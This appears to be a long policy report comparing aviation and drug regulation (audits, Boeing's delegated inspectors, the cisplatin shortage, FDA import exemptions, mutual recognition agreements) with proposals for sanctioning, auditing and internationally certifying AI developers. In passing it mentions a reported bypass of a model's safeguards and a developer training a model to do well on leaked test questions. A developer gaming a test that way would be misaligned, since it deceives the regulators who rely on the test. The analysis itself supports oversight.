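Two well-documented failures cannot show how often organization-level checks work. There is more data on airlines. The International Air Transport Association, the industry's main trade body, runs a safety audit and reports that airlines on its register have a lower accident rate than others. That difference can help a passenger choose an airline, but it doesn't show that the audit made those airlines safer.

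Safer airlines may be more likely to volunteer for an audit and to pass it. Suppose that all airlines fly equally often, and that half have one accident per million flights while the other half have three. If 90 percent of the safer half and 30 percent of the other half join the register, registered airlines will average 1.5 accidents per million flights and the rest 2.75. The audit would appear to cut the accident rate by almost half even if it changed nothing.

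A better study would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit, particularly those that had little choice about being audited. Some members were presumably in that position, because the association made the audit a condition of membership in the late 2000s. Researchers would still have to allow for the general improvement in aviation safety over the same years.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, scores countries on how well they oversee aviation. Countries with high scores tend to have fewer accidents, but they also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft, better airports and more radar. The effect of safety management systems is even harder to judge. A 2012 review for Australia's transport accident investigators found that some studies linked them to fewer accidents, but there was little good research and no agreement on which parts mattered most.

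All these studies are limited by how few accidents there are. In the five years before JATR reported, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At one crash per 2.5 million flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would have a fatal crash about once in 25 years. Suppose that audits halved the risk, and that audited and unaudited airlines each made 10 million flights a year. The audited group would average two fatal crashes a year and the unaudited group four, but in about a quarter of years the audited group would by chance have at least as many as the unaudited group.

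An airline's accident count also includes accidents caused by faults that began outside the airline. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. Ethiopian Airlines had a much better reputation, and its training had impressed American pilots. An inspector could reasonably have rated the two airlines very differently, but each lost an aircraft because of the same design.

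### Evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays

Boeing's delegated staff are a useful precedent for one narrow question in AI, which is how far the public can rely on evaluators whom a developer chooses and pays. The largest US developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Because these auditors will not be employees, a developer cannot cut their salaries, but it may be able to replace them after an unwelcome report. The FRONTIER Act's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result would not prevent that. A government could go further by assigning auditors itself or requiring a developer to get permission before dismissing one.

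The FAA's own engineers also lacked the information they needed about MCAS, so independent review alone would not have been enough. An AI evaluator should therefore see the developer's internal risk assessments, including drafts the developer did not intend to submit. The developer should also have to report any later change that makes the model more capable or weakens its safeguards, and to give the same information to everyone reviewing the model.

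Delegation has been part of US aviation for decades, and when JATR reported in 2019, only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. So Boeing's record doesn't show that paid evaluators always fail. But Boeing's staff checked aircraft against detailed rules, whereas AI evaluators would often have to decide for themselves what counts as safe enough.

A government could test paid evaluators much as the FAA tested Boeing's inspectors, by comparing their findings with its own. It would learn more if both examined the same models without seeing each other's results. Boeing and the FAA inspected in alternate weeks, so they usually examined different aircraft.

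## Whether regulators can suspend a producer the public depends on

Better evidence about a company is of little use if the regulator is afraid to act on it. Customers can often do without one product or switch to another, but closing a factory that makes most of a country's supply of a drug may leave patients untreated. The factory's owner knows that officials want to avoid this, so the threat of closure can deter the owner less than the threat of a milder penalty.

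Suppose a factory needs $20 million of repairs. Closing it would cost the owner $500 million, but the owner thinks there is only a 2 percent chance the regulator will close it. The expected loss is $10 million, so it is cheaper to leave the factory as it is. A ban on new products from the factory would cost the owner $100 million. If the regulator would impose that ban half the time, the expected loss is $50 million and the owner will pay for the repairs.

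### The cisplatin shortage of 2023

Cisplatin is an old, cheap chemotherapy drug for testicular, ovarian, lung and other cancers. In 2022 the Indian company Intas Pharmaceuticals supplied more than half of the US market, according to MDedge. FDA inspectors visited its plant near Ahmedabad that November and found torn quality records stuffed into bags, some with acid poured over them. The plant stopped production. By early 2023 cisplatin and a related drug, carboplatin, were scarce across the United States, which hindered cancer treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accord resumes making cancer drug cisplatin* reports that production restarted about a year after the inspection.

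Becker's says the FDA halted some of the plant's production, while MDedge reports that Intas closed the plant voluntarily. The FDA's letter fits the second account better, at least for cisplatin. In June 2023, the agency told Intas that the plant was on an import alert, but exempted 25 medically necessary drugs, including cisplatin and carboplatin (FDA, 2023). The exemption could not help patients while the plant was idle. As *Oncology Drug Shortages in America* points out, the FDA can force a company to stop making a drug but cannot force it to continue.

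The FDA attached conditions to the 25 exemptions. An independent expert had to review each batch's records and test results and certify its quality, but could do so up to 45 days after Intas had released it, by which time patients might have taken the drug. If a batch was already made and still in storage, an outside laboratory had to test it three times. In a warning letter that July, FDA (2023) declared the plant's drugs adulterated, so the agency was knowingly admitting medicines that broke US law.

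Other manufacturers could not fill the gap quickly. Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer increased their output of carboplatin, but not by enough. KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics* explains that companies make these drugs on special sterile lines, which they need FDA approval to expand or change. The industry was also losing money on about half of the generic drugs it made, so few companies wanted to invest. In June the FDA gave emergency permission to import cisplatin made in China.

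### Exemptions from import bans

The Intas exemptions were part of a wider practice. ProPublica found in 2025 that over a dozen years the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients made at more than 20 banned factories, nearly all in India. Two Intas plants received more than 50 of these exemptions in 2023. The FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs or tell patients about them. Congress had ordered the FDA in 2012 to report each year on how it relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but the agency did not mention these exemptions until 2024, in a footnote.

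Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for most of this period, called the exemptions a practical approach and said the agency believed the drugs were safe. Another former official argued that extra tests and outside reviewers made the chance of harm tiny. Inspectors replied that these safeguards still relied on companies the FDA had banned partly for unreliable or deceptive test results.

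ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three of the factories. The complaints cited about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths, though the drugs may not have caused them, as with other reports of side effects. But the FDA did not look for patterns of harm in the complaints, so it could not show that its confidence was justified.

Exemptions may also reduce the pressure on a factory to improve, because it can keep selling the drugs that patients find hardest to replace. The FDA banned imports from a Sun Pharma factory in India in 2022 but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. ProPublica reported in a follow-up that when inspectors returned in 2025, they again found dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs. The FDA kept the ban but continued to admit the still-exempt drugs. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate's aging committee wrote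 to the FDA that such exemptions put Americans' health at risk (ProPublica).

The FDA had helped create this dependence. It granted Sun more than 250 generic drug approvals after the late 2000s, when the company's violations began to mount. Woodcock said the agency knew which factories performed poorly but feared lawsuits if it refused new drugs because of a company's past. A regulator can most easily use a strong sanction before the public relies on the product. The FDA did so when it refused to approve apitegromab, while the Bloomington plant kept filling vials of other drugs.

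### Whether enforcement causes shortages

Manufacturing and quality problems contribute to nearly two-thirds of US drug shortages, according to *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*. The figure doesn't show how many shortages inspectors cause, because it doesn't separate factories that the FDA forced to stop from those that broke down or closed by choice. Even a contaminated factory that the FDA forced to stop might have had to stop anyway.

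Studies disagree about how enforcement affects drug shortages. The economist Christopher Stomberg found in 2016 that changes in the FDA's regulatory activity had a statistically significant effect on shortages of tablets and other non-injected drugs. The 2025 study of inspection grades found that the worst grade reduced the risk of a later shortage, because factories improved their processes. Both could be right, since a sudden increase in enforcement may interrupt supply at first, while repairs make it more reliable later. An average effect can also obscure a rare case like cisplatin, in which one closure removes half the supply.

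The market makes such cases worse. A federal task force studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. *Chinese whispers* reports that the task force found them more likely than similar drugs to be cheap and to be sterile injections. Prices rarely rose once a shortage began, and production typically did not recover to its earlier level during the shortage. Rivals therefore had little reason to keep spare capacity. A government that wants to be able to close a bad factory may have to pay for reserve stocks or a second supplier beforehand.

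### ValuJet and Boeing

Suspending an airline is easier when others fly the same routes. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider recertifying the discount airline, but the agency let it keep flying. On June 17, ValuJet agreed to stop all flights under an order negotiated with the FAA. It resumed flying at the end of September on a much smaller scale, and took the name AirTran the following year. Some passengers paid higher fares in the meantime, but the country did not run short of air travel.

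Boeing is much harder to replace. In May 2026 it had orders for more than 6,200 aircraft, and new customers for a 737 MAX or 787 would have to wait until the 2030s, according to AviationPros. After the door plug accident in January 2024, the FAA did not suspend Boeing's production certificate, but it announced that it would not approve any increase in MAX production, or any new production line, until the company had resolved its quality problems (FAA, 2024). *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) called the limit of 38 aircraft a month unprecedented.

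The FAA combined the limit with other measures, listed in its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). It put more inspectors in the factories, carried out a six-week audit and gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for correcting its problems and checking that each change was working. Senior FAA officials then met the company every week to go over its performance data, and reviewed its progress every month.

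Airlines kept receiving new aircraft, while Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could increase production. The sanction also suited the fault, since workers may have more time to follow procedures if they do not have to meet a rising production target.

The FAA raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the production lines. In May 2026 it supported an increase to 47, once Boeing had tested its system at that rate. Boeing is aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

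In November 2026 the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line or speed up production.

The limit did not always restrict Boeing's production. The company built fewer than 38 MAXs a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, and by September 2026 a shortage of wings was slowing its increase to 47 a month (Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*), so it is hard to say how much of the factory's improvement came from the sanction.

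The FAA used a second intermediate sanction when it took over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing, for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing could continue deliveries, but the FAA had to clear every aircraft. Boeing regained part of its authority to issue certificates in September 2025 and all of it on July 20, 2026, according to FAA (2026). The FAA still controls how fast Boeing can increase MAX production.

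### The Commerce restrictions and the Pentagon designation

The US government took action against Anthropic twice in 2026, once over two of its models and once over the company as a supplier. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 over emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

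This was a new use of both powers. The department had advised companies since 2009 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and a bill in Congress would have given it authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

The order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic said it could not separate them from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other Claude models stayed available, according to a company statement quoted by Awesome Capital (2026). The department revoked the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert), after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The courts may therefore never decide whether the department had this power.

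The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" as a company, regardless of which model it supplied. The designation followed a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic can still sell to other customers.

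The Pentagon based its designations on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

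The action against two products cut off every user, so it disrupted the public more than the Pentagon's action against the whole company, which restricted only one customer and its contractors. The number of products a sanction covers is therefore a poor guide to its severity.

Neither action was a safety license. Commerce's came closer, since the department was responding to a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards and lifted its order in return for better security. But it had not approved the models beforehand or published a standard for them to meet. The Pentagon was deciding whom to buy from, and an engineering fix would not settle a dispute about what the military may do with Claude. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

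### Graded sanctions for AI

A regulator that licensed both developers and models could adapt the measures the FAA and FDA use. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Fault it would suit | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| **Correction plan** with deadlines and frequent reviews | Poor records or late incident reports | Everything |
| **Loss of self-approval**, so that the regulator reviews changes the developer used to approve itself | Misclassified changes or unreliable internal tests | Everything, but updates would take longer |
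| **Limit on growth**, such as a ban on new releases or larger training runs | Safety work that cannot keep up with development | All existing models, and research within the limit |
| **Halt to training and internal use** | Weak security or containment | Public services, as during OpenAI's pause in September 2026 |
| **Restrictions on one model**, such as removing a tool or admitting only vetted users | A dangerous ability that only some uses expose | The model's other uses, and all other models |
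| **Suspension of one model**, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also allow | A danger that restrictions cannot control | The developer's other models |
| **Suspension of the developer** | Deception, or repeated refusal to correct serious faults | Only services the regulator exempts, and protection of the weights |

The regulator should not have to try these in order. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, starting with a correction plan makes no sense.

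The later steps would be believable only if customers had something to fall back on. A regulator could require each developer to keep an older approved model ready as a replacement, though this would not help if both models had the same flaw. It could also require developers to build in a way to cut off one group of users or one feature, which might have spared Anthropic's American customers in June. Switching to a rival is easy for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, but a hospital would have to test the new model first. Rivals might also lack the computing power to serve millions of extra users, much as Pfizer could not quickly make enough carboplatin.

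If the regulator exempted some services from a developer's suspension, it should publish the list, give each exemption an end date and test the models itself. A suspended developer would also need money and staff to guard its weights.

Because milder sanctions harm the public less, officials can use them for political reasons with less risk of an outcry. A law could require the regulator to give written reasons, allow an appeal, and state what the developer must do to end the sanction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the Commerce Department to publish similar information about its June order, but warned that without broader AI safety rules, the department might have no alternative to private, one-off directives.

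## Whether one country can rely on another's certificates and inspections

Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers sell in many countries. If every government checked every factory and design for itself, officials would spend much of their time repeating one another's work. American and European drug regulators avoid some of this by accepting each other's factory inspections, but they decide separately whether to approve each drug. Aviation authorities also accept much of each other's reviews of aircraft designs.

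### How the FDA assessed European inspectors

The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but they never fully carried out the agreement. A new version, the *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex* (USTR), took effect in November 2017. It requires each side to accept inspection reports from the other side's authorities once it has recognized them. Accepting a report means relying on its facts, but the two sides can still respond to those facts differently.

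Each EU member country has its own inspectors, so the FDA could not recognize the EU as a whole. For human medicines, it assessed 28 national authorities one at a time, including the UK's. Each had to show that it had the legal power to inspect, managed conflicts of interest, employed trained inspectors, had enough resources and could act against bad drugs. An authority's procedures did not have to be identical to the FDA's.

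EU countries already audited one another's inspectorates, and in 2014 they invited the FDA to observe. According to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the auditors watched national inspectors at work in a factory and judged the country's authority on 78 indicators. The authority then sent the FDA the audit report, four of its own inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors involved, and a list of the factories it oversaw. The FDA had 70 days to decide after it received translations. The EU audited the FDA in return and accepted it in 2017.

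The indicators were based on those of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of more than 50 regulators, including the FDA, that writes common standards for inspecting drug factories. Membership does not oblige a regulator to accept another member's inspections, but it meant that the FDA and the European regulators already shared standards before they began to assess each other.

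The US-EU mutual recognition agreement would have ended on July 15, 2019, if the FDA had received all the paperwork on time but had not finished its assessments by then. The FDA recognized the last authority, Slovakia's, on July 11, according to the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). That recognition covers only factories that make a single chemically synthesized ingredient for drugs taken by mouth, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The FDA's recognition of Malta excludes sterile drugs and biologics. Partial recognition let the FDA meet the deadline without relying on an authority to inspect factories that the authority was not ready to inspect.

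### What each side still decides

If a European regulator has questions about a factory in Indiana, it can ask the FDA for its inspection report and should receive it within 30 days. If the report is not enough, the regulator can ask the FDA to inspect again. It can also send its own inspectors at any time, although the agreement says this should be exceptional. It must notify the FDA of the visit in writing, and the FDA may join.

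Either side can reject an inspection report if it is inconsistent or inadequate, or if defects have turned up in the factory's drugs, but it has to explain why. It can also suspend its recognition of an authority. GAO found that the FDA still inspects some European factories because of a tip from a confidential informant or the likelihood of a lawsuit. It inspects others because US and European laws differ. The FDA regulates sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, but European regulators treat them as cosmetics, so those regulators may have no drug inspection report to share.

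The agreement covers most finished medicines and active ingredients for human use, as well as biotechnology products such as antibodies. Since May 2026 it has also covered veterinary medicines throughout the EU. It does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma, and it excludes blood, tissues and organs. It applies to factories owned by contractors as well as those owned by the drug company.

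A company still has to apply separately to the FDA and the European authorities for permission to sell a drug. The FDA also treats pre-approval inspections differently from routine ones, because a pre-approval inspection has to match a particular application and meet its deadline. The agreement allows either side to request a pre-approval inspection from the other, but the FDA said in 2023 that the two sides first needed to understand each other's programs. In the meantime, the FDA uses reports from routine European inspections to help decide whether a factory needs a pre-approval inspection. GAO found that the FDA used foreign regulators' information more than 120 times in reviewing drug applications between fiscal years 2021 and 2023.

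The EU and the United States can respond differently to the same violation. If a European authority issues a statement of non-compliance, the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU, whereas an FDA warning letter does not itself stop sales. Regulators can therefore share inspections without having a common policy on shortages or on how much risk patients should bear.

Recognition also saves companies money on testing. Since July 2019, the EU's qualified persons have not had to retest batches made and tested in the United States.

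### Inspections avoided and redirected

The FDA used European reports in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023, according to GAO. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, puts the number at 198 for 2024. The FDA itself carried out 972 routine and for-cause drug inspections that year, so partners supplied about one in six of the total.

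Figures for 2025 are harder to interpret. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 inspections by partners, while its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 392 recognized routine inspections, 368 for the EU and 24 for the UK. The second report also covers animal drugs and more kinds of biologics, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so it is unclear whether the FDA relied on its partners more or less than the year before.

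The FDA has sent more of its inspectors to Asia as its need to visit Europe has fallen. In 2024 it inspected 34 percent of the Indian factories in its catalog and 28 percent of the Chinese ones, compared with 24 percent of those in the United States. The agreement probably contributed to this, though the FDA also had a backlog from the pandemic. But inspectors have lost some of their easier trips. FDA officials told GAO that travel was the biggest reason inspectors quit, and described one journey to China that took 41 hours.

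Regulators can also share inspections of factories in third countries. In 2020, the FDA began accepting European reports on factories in countries such as India and China, but it used only about 30 in fiscal year 2021 and fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were traveling less. Since October 2025, the EU has allowed its national authorities to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, case by case. This could save more work than sharing inspections of domestic factories, but one of the regulators still has to inspect each factory.

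Drug companies see a wider trend toward reliance. *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026), from EFPIA, which represents Europe's research-based drug industry, reports 25 percent fewer inspections than in 2015–2019. Inspections by one PIC/S member of factories in another's territory were at their lowest since 2015. The companies want fewer inspections and may be too quick to credit reliance for the decline. They also described remaining obstacles, such as an agency rejecting a report because its scope is worded slightly differently, or following internal guidance to visit every factory at least once every five years.

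Some of the repeat inspections that these agreements eliminate were useful. Inspectors differ in strictness, and a new inspector's grade can be more informative than a returning one's, so a second team may notice something the first missed. Regulators have to judge whether that team would find more at a factory another agency has just visited or at one nobody has seen for years.

### Validating a foreign aircraft design

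Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, a 1944 aviation treaty, countries must recognize the airworthiness certificate issued by an aircraft's country of registration if the standards behind the certificate at least match international minimums. This lets an airliner fly from Toronto to Paris without a new French inspection of its design.

The rule does not require France to accept the same design for aircraft on the French register. A manufacturer that wants to sell abroad usually needs the aviation authority in the buyer's country to approve the design too, which is called validation. If the second authority repeated the whole certification, the work would be expensive and would mostly repeat calculations that the first had already checked.

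Bilateral agreements limit the repetition. The US-EU agreement took effect in 2011, and the US has similar arrangements with other countries. These agreements depend on each authority's confidence in the other's system. The procedures shared by the FAA and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority describe the two certification systems as "sufficiently equivalent or compatible in structure and performance", so, as with drug inspections, the systems don't have to be identical.

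The US and EU procedures classify applications as basic or non-basic. A basic application raises no issue that the second authority needs to examine, so that authority relies on the first authority's findings. The FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain EASA Type Certificate (TC)* (2019) allows 15 working days to process a complete application for a basic supplemental type certificate. For a non-basic application, the FAA has 30 working days just to review the paperwork and ask for anything missing.

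A non-basic application gets a technical review focused on particular questions. According to Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, a new type certificate is always non-basic. Boeing has to apply through the FAA for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to approve its new 777X. EASA then meets Boeing and the FAA, looks for unusual features such as the aircraft's folding wingtips, and sets its own list of requirements. It can concentrate on those features and on places where European and American rules differ, and rely on the FAA for much of the rest.

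Sorting features by whether they are new or dangerous saves the second authority work where the first is most likely to be right. But someone has to recognize which features are new or dangerous, so a manufacturer that plays down a change can mislead both authorities.

### Rating countries that oversee airlines

Since 1992, the FAA has assessed the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, because its inspectors cannot visit every foreign airline's home base. Under the International Aviation Safety Assessment program, assessors use standards from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to check whether a country has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and working systems for licensing and supervising airlines.

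The FAA places countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can normally keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not start new US routes, and US airlines could not sell seats under their own names on flights operated by Mexican airlines.

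This puts pressure on a government without cutting off travel, but it treats a careful airline the same as a careless one from the same country. The EU's safety list can treat airlines from the same country differently. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, but took Lion Air off the list in 2016 while most of the others stayed on it.

### How the 737 MAX weakened trust in the FAA

Other authorities customarily looked to the FAA for guidance on the safety of American aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash, on March 10, 2019, they acted before it did. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, and Indonesia followed the same day. Britain, the EU and others acted on March 12, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on March 13, a few hours after Canada did.

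The agreements permitted these groundings, because an authority that accepts another's findings still controls its own airspace and the aircraft on its register. The damage to trust was clearer when EASA, which had validated the MAX in 2017, refused to rely on the FAA's review of Boeing's repairs. It insisted on approving the changes itself and on carrying out a wider review of the design.

EASA first reviewed MCAS, the automated software behind both crashes, then extended its review to the entire flight control system. It also examined how pilots would cope with failures, and ran its own flight tests in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again that November, and EASA did so ten weeks later, in January 2021. EASA let pilots silence a distracting stall warning if it was false, and temporarily barred one type of high-precision landing approach.

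A review can be worthwhile even if it mainly confirms that a repair works. The FAA had been wrong about this aircraft before, so the public had reason to want a second opinion from engineers who did not depend on its assumptions. Airlines might still think those differences were too small to justify such a large review.

Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. China had its own safety concerns, but it was also in a trade dispute with the United States, and outsiders could not easily tell how much each contributed to the delay.

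### The threat to decertify Canadian aircraft

In January 2026, the United States openly used aircraft certification in a trade dispute. Canada had not yet approved several business jets made by the American company Gulfstream, and on January 29 President Trump accused it of refusing illegally. TRT World's *Trump moves to decertify Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream row* (2026) quotes his announcement that the US was "hereby decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other Canadian-made aircraft until Canada certified the Gulfstream jets.

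The president also threatened tariffs. Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* reported that 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft, including regional jets and helicopters, were in service on the US register. Grounding them would have disrupted American airlines and their passengers. According to the article, it was doubtful that the FAA, which is responsible for certification, had the legal power to do what the president wanted.

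Canada cleared the G500 and G600 first (Faust, *Canadian aircraft decertification*, 2026). It certified the larger G700 and G800 on February 23, less than four weeks after the threat (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026).

Canada may have been about to approve the jets anyway, since the FAA and EASA had both certified the G800 in April 2025. But validation is useful only if the second authority is free to say no or take longer. Once a government has threatened retaliation, outsiders can learn less about the aircraft from a quick approval.

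The threat also ran in the other direction when the president proposed to withdraw approval from thousands of aircraft without identifying a fault in any of them. An airline that buys a foreign aircraft and the bank that finances it both expect the aircraft to lose its certificate only for safety reasons. If governments withdrew approvals over trade disputes, companies would have less reason to rely on those approvals, and regulators would have less reason to give up their own checks.

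### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that governments set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. A jurisdiction would qualify if its government enforced international standards on the developers within its borders.

The organization would have no police force, so its members would enforce its rules. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs to them. A country could be required to adopt both measures to get a certificate, which would stop it from benefiting from the system while trading freely with countries outside it.

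The proposal draws on ICAO, which audits governments and leaves its members to act on the results, and on similar bodies that oversee shipping and combat money laundering. The FAA's rating of countries is another close precedent. In both cases, the assessor judges a few dozen governments instead of every company. National regulators would keep the details of their developers' work, so an international body would not need access to model weights.

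The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can identify an aircraft by its registration, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Anyone with an internet connection can use a foreign model without importing any goods. Limits on chips would be easier to enforce because only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

The larger difficulty is that the most advanced developers are concentrated in the United States and China. If an international organization refused to certify either country, it would be asking its other members to give up much of the best AI. If it certified both whether or not they met its standards, it would have little influence. ICAO's members also had decades of experience to draw on when they agreed on minimum standards for aircraft, whereas governments have not yet agreed on what makes a frontier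 model safe or a developer well run.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, recommends a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would combine product approval with organization approval internationally, but governments would have to give the network a power to pause development that most have not yet given their own regulators.

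### The Paris Call and the testing institutes

By December 2026, governments had agreed only to something much weaker. On November 9, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups also signed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. More signatories can join later.

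The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the idea that frontier models cross borders and that no state or company can manage all their risks alone. French president Emmanuel Macron set out three priorities at the talks: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*).

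The signers of Macron's Paris Call promised outside testing only "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call does not commit any government to accept another's test results, so it is a statement of shared aims rather than a mutual recognition agreement. Its incident alerts could still be useful, because a regulator that relies on others needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. The US-EU drug agreement has an alert system for the same reason.

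Government testing institutes have more experience of working together. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. That November, nine countries and the EU launched a network of testing institutes, which has since held joint exercises where members run the same tests and compare results. They can discover, for example, that a small difference in setup changes a model's score. This resembles the early work of PIC/S more than the US-EU agreement, since the institutes are developing common methods and are not bound to accept one another's conclusions.

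Cooperation also depends on governments continuing to allow it. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, which showed that a friendly country can lose access to the models it is supposed to test. A formal agreement could require a government to give notice and reasons when it restricts access, as the drug agreement does when one side suspends one of the other side's authorities.

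### Whether to share model tests or developer inspections

Model tests would be easier to share at first. A model's weights can be copied exactly, so a test result from London also applies in Paris, provided both countries get the same version with the same tools and filters. A second institute can repeat some of the tests over a secure connection, without holding the weights. If its results differ, the two institutes can look for the reason.

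Secrecy limits what institutes can share with each other. Test questions about pathogens or hacking could help criminals, and a developer that obtained them could train its model to do well on the test. The US benchmark for covered frontier models is classified. An institute might therefore send its partners a score without the questions, and the partners couldn't judge what the score means. The FDA had a similar problem when a foreign regulator sent it a three-page inspection report that was too brief to use.

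Sharing inspections of developers could save more work. A developer generally protects its weights with one security system, whichever countries its customers live in. It would also have good reason to object to separate inspections by a dozen governments, because every extra visitor with access to sensitive systems adds to the risk of a leak.

A detailed report on a developer's security would be valuable to anyone who wanted to steal its models, including other governments. Drug inspection reports are sensitive too, because they contain trade secrets. In 2012 Congress authorized the FDA to share them with foreign governments without the company's consent, but only if the FDA certifies that the foreign government can protect them and gets a written promise that it will. A leak would be worse for AI, because someone who used the report to steal a frontier model's weights could remove the model's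 safeguards, whereas a stolen drug recipe mainly costs its owner money.

One way around this is to share only the conclusion, such as whether the developer could keep out a well-funded criminal group. The foreign government would then have to trust the inspectors without seeing their evidence. It could build that trust by adapting the FDA's method for assessing European authorities. Its officials could watch some inspections, read a small sample of reports at the developer's premises, and check the inspectors' training and independence. They could also begin with partial recognition, for instance by accepting a partner's findings on incident reporting before those on security.

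An agreement to rely on each other's inspections of frontier AI developers would be less balanced than the one for drugs. The United States and Europe both have many drug factories, so each side gained from the other's inspections. Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect and would rely on American officials for nearly everything. They could offer testing expertise in return, as Britain has, or bargain together for access.

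Governments could share facts about a model and still make separate decisions about its release, as drug regulators do. One country might accept a model that is good at finding software flaws because its companies need help with security, while another might reject it because it judges its hospitals too poorly defended against cyberattacks. Governments would also need to avoid all relying on the same test. Several authorities had accepted the 737 MAX before the first crash, but much of their confidence rested on a single review by the FAA. A government that accepts a partner's results could guard against this by running a few of the most important tests itself.
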